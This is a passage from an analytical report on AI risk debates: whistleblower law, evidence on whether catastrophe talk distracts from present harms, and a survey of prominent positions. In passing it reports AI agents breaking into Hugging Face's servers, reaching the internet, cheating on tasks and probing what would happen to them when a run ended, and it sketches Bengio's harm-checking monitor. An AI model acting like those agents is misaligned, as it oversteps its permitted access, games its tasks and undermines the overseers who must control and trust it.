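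### What the law protects

California became the first American state to protect people who report catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent these reports. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, but are protected even if it turns out to be wrong. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the problem.

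The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a danger by accident may not qualify. Covered employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, but the act doesn't protect them if they go to a newspaper. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An employee who found that a model was turning down job applicants because of their race would have to rely on other laws, such as California's general protection for people who report illegal acts.

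The European Union's rules are broader in some respects. Its AI Act extends a 2019 directive on whistleblowers to anyone who reports a breach of the act. The directive also covers contractors, shareholders and former employees, and it protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe somebody has broken the rules. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI employees nationwide, including those who report dangers that break no law.

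These laws work best for someone who has noticed a particular problem. If a member of the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in May 2026 had wanted to warn the attorney general, the Californian act would have required reasonable cause to think the behaviour might lead to a disaster on the scale the act describes. The agents did not attack anyone until two months later. An employee who believes only that the whole industry is moving too fast has no specific danger to report, and can speak candidly only if the employer tolerates it or by leaving.

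## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 letters often argued that attention to catastrophic risk from AI takes attention or resources from the harm AI is already doing. This distraction argument could hold even if the warnings were true. Its best-known version is a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price, who argued for a low bar in reply to the editorial, quotes its claim that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

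Before ChatGPT was released, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract from pressing issues. One thought Bostrom's and Tegmark's books had wonderful stories that made superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this didn't make it the greatest risk.

People who make the argument may mean that talk of catastrophe diverts any of four things:

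- Public concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about bias or lost jobs. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to "focus our attention on problems of today".
- Press coverage: stories about doomsday replace stories about present harms. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by ethicists who criticise technology leaders for such talk, and also blames the reporters who invite it.
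- Money and researchers: donors and scientists choose catastrophic risk over problems that people already have.
- Regulation: legislators write rules for hypothetical systems and neglect the ones in use.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. To establish any of them, we would have to show that present harms get less attention than they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. Showing that extinction gets a lot of attention isn't enough, because that attention might otherwise have gone to sport or foreign policy.

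Calling talk of catastrophe a "distraction" also implies that it doesn't deserve the attention it gets. Someone who takes extinction seriously could agree that discussing it uses up time and think the time well spent. Studies of attention can't settle that disagreement, because it is about the size of the risk.

### The argument spelled out

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs what critics had said in the media as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has the four effects in the table below, and the second is that anything with those effects distracts from present harms. The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention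 from present harms.

| Claimed effect | Their main reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Executives have long done this in other industries, usually by playing risks down |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Companies also react to present failures, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that had produced biased and inaccurate pictures |
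| Politicians concentrate on future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They also reject the second premise, because attention and money are not always fixed. A new investor in AI might fund work on both bias and extinction. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing prejudice from training data could be a priority for someone worried about present harms but look useless to someone worried about extinction.

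The reply about investment is convincing, but the one about companies is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues mention the agreements that OpenAI allegedly used to keep employees from telling regulators about risks, and infer that the company wanted less discussion of harm in general. But a company could silence its employees about its own products and still be happy for politicians to spend their time on future AI. A lack of proof that talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms also doesn't show that it has no such effect. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so critics may want an assessment from someone less involved.

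Talk of extinction could draw attention from present harms even if no company intends it to. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers described this simpler mechanism in a 2023 essay: people and institutions have limited attention, and they take cues from one another about where to direct it. If enough prominent people talk about extinction, everyone else may follow. We need measurements to find out whether this happens.

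### What headlines do to people's worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans that June.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned one group of participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, and a third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in the writing would not affect the results.

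Afterwards, participants rated harms on capability (how likely they thought AI was to cause the harm, or to be capable of causing it), likelihood (the chance of the harm happening within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. The "first result" is from February for capability and from May for likelihood and impact.

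| Rating | Scale | First result | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Two of the three ratings of immediate harm also rose the first time, though they should have fallen if the distraction argument were right. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, we would expect three or four to pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correcting for this, both increases in the table's five-point ratings of existential harm remained significant, but for immediate harm, only the February increase did.

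The fall of 0.42 in May is the best evidence in the study for the distraction argument. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. This result narrowly missed the threshold after correction, and it did not recur in June, when more people took part. By our rough calculation from the published figures, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large fall is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

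Ratings are also a weak test of whether one concern displaces another. Participants could give every harm a ten, while a minister with time for one bill has to choose. The participants read a few headlines in one sitting, but the argument is about months or years of coverage. And the control group read nothing, so reading about extinction didn't take the place of reading about bias, as it might for newspaper readers when an editor has room for only one of the two stories.

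In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes stated the conclusion more carefully than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The experiments support that statement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, an overview from September 2026, still treats the wider question as contested. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals' thinking, but not in funding or regulation. It also cites Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

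### Is worry a limited stock?

The public version of the argument relies on what psychologists call the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, that people have limited emotional resources and so worry less about one threat when they become more worried about another. Some studies found that concern about climate change fell after the financial crisis of 2008. The rival hypothesis is that people frightened by one danger become more alert to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* both describe the evidence on limited worry as mixed.

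The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of whether a new threat reduces concern about an existing one, because it was frightening and arrived almost overnight. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, how serious it was for themselves and their families, ratings fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19.

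People did talk about climate change less, however. Evensen and colleagues also examined nearly 124 million tweets from Britain and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that attention to climate change fell in the United States, Italy and China as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

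This suggests how the experiments and some of the critics could both be right. People may still care about biased software while hearing and saying less about it. The comparison isn't exact, because two dangers from AI are more alike than a virus and a warming planet, so worry about one may spread more easily to the other. But they also compete for attention from the same technology reporters and parliamentary committees.

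For public concern, then, the distraction argument has little support. It could still be right about the institutions that decide what gets attention.

### What newspapers cover

If extinction dominated news about AI, we would expect a large share of articles to mention it. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms or risks from AI. The articles came from 27 countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count in more than one category.

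| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. The case that a present harm has been neglected is strongest for environmental harm, since AI already uses a lot of electricity and water. But even if every article about existential risk had been about the environment instead, the environment would still have received less than a fifth of the coverage that societal risks did.

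These figures have weaknesses. Paywalls and missing pages kept Allaham and his colleagues from collecting about three-quarters of the articles they had identified, so we can learn little from the results about newspapers that charge readers. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the harms, and about 15% of the 1,060 decisions they checked were plainly wrong, which could matter a lot for a category as small as existential risk. They also pooled nearly three years of coverage, so we can't see whether stories about discrimination became rarer in the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared.

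Coverage became more alarming after ChatGPT came out. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. More of them also mentioned "AI risks" without saying which. That vagueness may itself be a problem, because a reader who sees only "risks" can't tell whether to call for an audit of hiring software or a treaty on superintelligence.

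A falling share wouldn't necessarily mean less coverage. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI one year, 20 of them about discrimination, and 200 the next year, 30 of them about discrimination. The share has dropped from 20% to 15%, but the number of stories about discrimination has risen by half. Researchers have found sharp growth in coverage of AI, so the share could easily have fallen while the number of stories rose.

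An outlet's politics also affects which harms it reports. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, found that right-leaning American outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles about AI's harms, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets ran some stories complaining that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. Right-leaning outlets were also more likely to write about extinction, but this evidently didn't stop them from writing about bias.

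Extinction therefore did not dominate the news articles in this sample, but it is still unknown whether coverage of it displaced some stories about present harms. To find out, researchers would have to count each kind of story month by month and compare outlets that covered the extinction statement with similar ones that ignored it.

### Money and researchers

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Grunewald's 2023 analysis of internet searches and grants. He found that interest in AI ethics had grown or stayed steady while talk of extinction spread, and that AI ethics organisations had continued to receive funding. His evidence is now old, and he had a stake in the answer because he worked on AI governance and placed himself closer to the people worried about existential risk.

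In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. DAIR, Gebru's institute, received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so they may have settled some of the August 2023 grants before the letters appeared. But that can't explain the $500 million over five years that ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised in October 2025 for work on how AI affects people's lives.

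Growth in funding alone doesn't disprove distraction, because funding might have grown faster without talk of extinction. It matters more that the two kinds of work have mostly had different donors. Open Philanthropy came to AI risk from a list of causes that included global health and the treatment of farm animals. Without its interest in AI, it would probably have spent more on those causes than on Gebru's institute. In that case, those who lost out were, say, people at risk of malaria rather than victims of biased software.

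A trade-off is more likely in public spending. The British government put an initial £100 million into the body that became its AI Safety Institute. A technology ministry can't spend the same money on testing models for dangerous abilities and on checking benefits software. We can't say what the £100 million displaced without knowing what else the ministry was considering.

Researchers' time is also limited. A doctoral student who spends five years on loss of control doesn't spend them on discrimination. In July 2023, as Price mentions, the *Washington Post* reported that students at elite universities such as Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". But many of those students might otherwise have taken jobs building AI products, and some learned skills that are useful for both subjects. The evidence suggests that established organisations have not lost funds. It is plausible that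 talk of catastrophe diverts students and public money from present harms, but this evidence is not enough to estimate how much.

### What legislatures did

If fear of catastrophe drew attention from present harms, legislatures that acted on one would have tended to neglect the other. The European Union and three American states provide a rough test of this.

| Legislature | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
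|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, 2024: bans on practices such as social scoring, and duties for AI used in hiring, credit and public benefits | The same act: developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks |
| California | 2025 law on companion chatbots: operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025 |
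| New York | 2025 law with a similar requirement for AI companions | RAISE Act, 2025: the largest developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| Illinois | 2024 law against discrimination by AI in employment, and a 2025 ban on AI therapy | None before 2026 |

State legislators seem able to think about more than one kind of danger at a time. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's two laws about two weeks apart. New York's legislature passed both of its laws in a single session. Illinois protected job applicants and therapy patients before it had any law on catastrophic risk.

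Talk of catastrophe may still have had a weaker effect, since the laws on present harms might have been stronger without it. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. He said the bill covered too many harmless tools, and he didn't say that catastrophe was more urgent. Business groups had opposed the bill, and resistance from the companies it would have affected explains the veto at least as well as distraction does.

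Europe is a more awkward case because its rules on large-scale AI risk are already in force, while people wrongly rejected by hiring software must wait longer for protection. Developers of the most capable models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. The main duties for AI used in hiring, credit and benefits were due a year later, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments had postponed them to December 2027, and other duties for high-risk systems to August 2028.

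This result fits the distraction argument, but it seems to have had a different cause. The European Commission said that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready, and it wanted to reduce the burden on business. The amendments also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which are both present harms, and this suggests that legislators were not preoccupied with catastrophe. Still, people who worry about injustice can fairly point out that the delay fell on the part of the law they cared about most.

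In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI served both causes. It dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Both causes lost when President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had once accepted the distraction argument, but later that year he said he had been wrong. He thought the two camps had often benefited from each other's policy work since the executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

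### One institute, two subjects

The British AI Safety Institute is the best single example in support of the distraction argument. When the government set up the institute in November 2023, it said the institute would examine everything from social harms such as bias to the unlikely but extreme risk of losing control of AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

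In this case, a public body covered two subjects from one budget, and ministers explicitly dropped one of them. The institute's original plans included bias, so we can see what it might otherwise have done. Other British regulators still deal with discrimination and privacy, but they don't have the institute's staff or its early access to companies' models.

Even so, ministers did not exclude present harms in general. The institute also took on fraud and child sexual abuse, which already have victims, and formed a team with the Home Office to study the criminal use of AI. The announcement came three days after the American vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that AI must remain free from ideological bias and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The announcement's reference to freedom of speech suggests that ministers were at least partly thinking of Washington.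 Fear of catastrophe had helped to create the institute, but politics probably had as much to do with the decision to drop bias from its work as that fear did.

Legislatures have repeatedly acted on both catastrophic risks and present harms, so talk of catastrophe does not necessarily keep them from regulating present harms. But when one office has to choose between the two, an official can use the seriousness of catastrophic risk as a reason to stop working on injustice.

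### Do present harms crowd out catastrophe?

If attention is limited, talk of present harms can also draw attention from catastrophic risks. The *Nature* editors asked people to stop talking about doomsday, and researchers at the 2016 White House symposia insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Hoes and Gilardi showed some of their participants headlines about immediate harms, but the tests they report cover only the effect of headlines about extinction. Their result therefore doesn't show whether reading about present harms reduces concern about extinction. Reading about bias might lead a person to take the larger danger more seriously or to dismiss it as science fiction.

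Newsom's 2024 veto is the clearest example of present harms being used as a reason not to act on catastrophic risk. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. He also feared that it would burden California's companies and hold back innovation, so concern for present harms may have been the easier of the two reasons to defend. A year later he signed a milder law on the same subject.

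Some people who fear catastrophe complain instead that American conservatives came to associate "AI safety" with censorship and concerns about bias, and stopped listening to warnings of every kind. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the administration also wanted fewer rules for the industry, so it might well have changed the name anyway.

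*AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argued that warning of catastrophe is no reason to be silent about present harms. A writer can address both more easily than an office with twenty staff can. An agency that can afford one new team must choose between testing whether models can help people make weapons and investigating hiring software, and either choice will disappoint someone. It can at least publish its reasons and say who else, if anyone, will do the other work.

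## The range of public voices

By late 2026, at least seven positions on AI had prominent defenders. They differed over how soon AI would become very powerful and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe, and people who agreed about both sometimes wanted opposite policies. People who argue about whether one risk distracts from another usually picture only two sides, one afraid of extinction and the other concerned with present harm. That picture leaves out President Trump, who wants faster development, and Yann LeCun, who thinks the methods behind today's AI will never reach human-level intelligence.

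### Stop building it

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is their conclusion about superhuman AI built with anything like present methods. They start from the fact that engineers train a model until it behaves well in the situations they test, although many different goals could produce that behaviour. They compare training to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes and left them with a taste for sugar. People then invented sweeteners that taste like sugar but provide almost no energy. They think a machine much cleverer than people would want things that only loosely resemble what its makers rewarded, and that it would push humanity aside to get them, leaving nobody alive to correct the mistake.

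In an interview described in IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years*, Soares put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 50%. Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* notes that most researchers and industry leaders give much lower odds. Soares wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI but allow narrower work, such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. In the book, he and Yudkowsky suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best 2024 AI chips without international monitoring.

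Both men gain readers and donors if people believe them. But Soares has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years, which is good evidence that he is sincere. It also suggests he was already pessimistic when language models could barely write a paragraph, so recent events can't be the main reason for his pessimism.

He and Yudkowsky do think recent events support them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, an anniversary essay by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), points to the cheating by OpenAI's agents, some of which also looked into what would happen to them when a run ended. We would expect behaviour like this if their theory were true, but we would also expect it under the more modest theory that training rewards cheating, which doesn't imply that everyone will die.

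Their view is harder to find evidence against, because they think a weak model's good behaviour reveals little about a much stronger one. The best contrary evidence would be a method for reading a model's goals that correctly predicted how it acted in situations its makers had never tested. Their view would also be weakened if unintended goals became rarer as models became more capable. There was little sign of that in the summer of 2026.

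### A serious danger that law and research can reduce

Geoffrey Hinton's argument is simpler and doesn't depend on a theory of how machines acquire goals. He argues that people have never made anything cleverer than themselves, so they don't know what will happen and should be careful. He told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but added that nobody knew how to estimate it. The possible causes he mentioned included new viruses, cyberattacks and the chaos AI could cause just by talking to people.

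Yoshua Bengio worries most about systems that act instead of only answering questions. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that companies must not deploy models that could evade human control, and that such models were "on the horizon". He has founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build an alternative he calls Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how likely statements were to be true. A company could use it to check an agent by estimating the chance that each action would cause harm before the agent took it, and blocking the action if that chance was above a set limit.

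This would avoid giving the checking system dangerous goals, but that system would have to understand the agent's plans, so it might need to be nearly as capable as the agent. Companies also make money from agents' ability to act, and would have to accept the cost and delay of checking them. Bengio therefore wants laws as well as research.

Bengio's project LawZero began in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, several of whom worry about catastrophic risk, so it benefits when people share his fears. Hinton was an early investor in the AI company Cohere, which would give him a reason to play down the danger.

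Ten years without a disaster would not refute Hinton, since he gives that outcome a 90% chance. Smaller events are more informative. If companies ran far more capable agents for several years and the incidents became rarer and milder, his 10% estimate for a disaster would begin to look too high.

### Developers who warn and build

Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and now runs Anthropic, so he has both studied the danger and helped create it. In September 2025 he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay warning of damage to civilisation unless people intervened quickly, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

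In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, which was the fear behind the employees' letter in July. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had done little damage only because their abilities were limited. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would pass the financial threshold for a catastrophe in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues.

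Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of progress, with governments helping where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

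Amodei thought the pause that others had requested in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people well. He compared studying them to learn about dangerous AI with experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026, he wrote, could teach researchers a great deal, and an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to value time more in 2026. But the comparison with bacteria goes too far, because Amodei had found useful safety problems in the much weaker systems of 2016. A pause in 2023 might also have given governments time to train inspectors and pass laws.

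Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would help against criminals who might misuse a product, but it would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company could still use the withheld model to build the next one.

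In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, resident evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Amodei still considered a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, everyone would lose its benefits, and he believed that careful developers could make it safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that belief.

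He also explained how building AI could make other companies' AI safer, which he calls a "race to the top". When people choose Anthropic over another company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell that company why. He says that after a few such messages, the other company usually becomes much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

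Whether companies take on evaluators is a fair test of this theory, and the early results are encouraging. By mid-November, OpenAI had taken on evaluators whom Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) described in *AI #195* as "somewhat embedded", and an accord between the White House and AI companies recommended similar steps. It is harder to tell whether anyone has slowed down, because outsiders would need to know how quickly the companies would otherwise have moved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released more models by mid-November, but this doesn't show that Amodei failed, since he had said that progress would still seem fast. His botnet forecast is easier to check. If no swarm of agents comes close to such an attack in tests by September 2027, he was too pessimistic about timing.

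Amodei has a great deal to gain. Anthropic was due to go public on 19 November. Quartz had already described his January essay as partly "a positioning statement", meaning that it also presented Anthropic favourably. The blogger Alberto Romero notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw the September essay as marketing for the share sale. An agreed limit on speed could also protect whoever was ahead when it began, and Romero thought Anthropic and OpenAI were far ahead. But a limit that worked would cost both companies revenue, and a chief executive who only wanted a high share price would hardly choose the months before a sale to call for one.

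### Injustice and corporate power first

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at Gebru's institute, DAIR, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies. In their view, people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction both spread the idea that machines are about to think, which helps companies sell products and raise money. Meanwhile, they say, employers use the products to replace or underpay workers, and officials use them to deny people services. In its June 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute likewise asked people to focus less on what AI might become and more on who controls it.

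Their best argument is that if a few companies own the computers and the data, those companies will choose which risks to take, and other people will suffer most of the harm. This is as true of a benefits algorithm as of a superintelligence. Bender has also suggested that rich people find extinction so interesting because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first" (quoted by Bristow and colleagues). That may explain some people's interest, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

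These critics think the serious harm from AI has already begun. They consider a rogue AI so unlikely that it shouldn't affect policy. They want legal liability, stronger unions and rules that don't rely on companies to regulate themselves. They depend on foundation grants, book sales and university jobs, which gives them some reason to emphasise the harms they study, though the companies they criticise have far more at stake.

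The claim about hype has held up worst. Bristow and colleagues mention a jibe that language models are "spicy autocorrect", which is difficult to reconcile with agents that can break into a company's servers. If models continue to improve at that rate, the critics will have been wrong about the technology. They could still be right about power, because a company gains power as the AI it owns becomes more capable. Undermining that part of their case would require evidence that AI was spreading control more widely, or that the people now subject to its decisions were gaining ways to contest them.

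### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that companies exaggerate, but they still consider AI important. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared it to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed the world. They object to treating AI as "a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

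Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages that people often confuse. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Then people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work, which is usually the slowest stage. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. They gained much more after rearranging their buildings around many small motors, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar speed, particularly in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are strict.

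This also affects what Narayanan and Kapoor think about catastrophe. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, and they argue that an AI system can harm people only if somebody gives it power, which institutions can withhold or take back. They won't give a probability of extinction because they don't think anyone can estimate one well enough to guide policy. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents from any source. For example, if AI helps criminals find weaknesses in software, defenders should use it to find and repair those weaknesses first.

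Early figures supported their view. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Doctors adopted AI faster. The share who told the American Medical Association that they used it at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, but much of that use was for paperwork, such as writing notes, rather than for choosing treatments.

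The Hugging Face incident is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Nobody decided to give those agents power over another company's computers, and the agents took it anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security measures would have prevented the break-in. That may be true, but their argument depends on institutions taking such measures in time. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, argues that people like the essay mainly because they want it to be true.

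In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expected superintelligence within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a system that could do almost everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it came soon. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned against relying on weak evidence in their favour. Interest in their essay grew after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that this was strange, because their argument had never depended on whether the next model was impressive.

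The two authors are turning the essay into a book, so they benefit from its popularity. Companies can also benefit by citing the essay against regulation, although it supports them less than its title suggests. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend new work, points out that the essay's argument doesn't apply to laws on deepfakes, job losses or environmental damage.

### The wrong methods

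LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long said that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments compares text with sight. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes by that age. That is about as much data as the text used to train one of the largest language models, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The child learns how objects move and fall by seeing it happen, while the model is trained only on what people have written. He concludes that machines need to learn from video or from the physical world.

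The comparison shows that text and sight contain different things, but counting bytes exaggerates the difference. Most of what reaches the eye is unchanged from the moment before, and children born blind still learn to reason.

He has also argued that language models fail at long tasks. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a fatal mistake at each word, the chance that it writes *n* words without one is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% for a thousand words and less than 0.01% for ten thousand. The calculation is correct if the model can never notice and repair a mistake, but by 2026 models often could. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that models write most of the code at major AI companies, which they could hardly do if every error were fatal.

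LeCun calls fears of extinction overblown and thinks engineers can build obedience and empathy into future systems. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that uses the approach he prefers, so he would profit if investors lost faith in language models.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares his doubts about the technology but draws different conclusions about policy. Marcus, who earns part of his living from sceptical essays and books, argued in the *New York Times* in September 2025 that simply making models bigger was no longer working. He wants developers to combine them with explicit rules and logic. He signed the 2023 pause letter and has called for a government agency to regulate AI, because unreliable systems can do harm too.

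Marcus has made his scepticism easy to test. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage that AI would not be able to do eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027, such as writing long programs without bugs or making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus stands to lose $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. The solution claimed in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, makes the bet look riskier for Marcus. LeCun and Marcus can reply that the newest systems are more than plain language models, because they also run programs, search for solutions and check their work. If so, the two sceptics may have been right about what was missing but wrong about how long developers would take to add it.

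### Restraint costs more than it saves

President Trump answered Amodei's essay by refusing to slow down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Romero. His administration had argued the same since 2025, saying that if the United States held back, China would take the lead in a technology that determines military and economic power, and Americans would live with AI that someone else controls. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that burdened AI companies.

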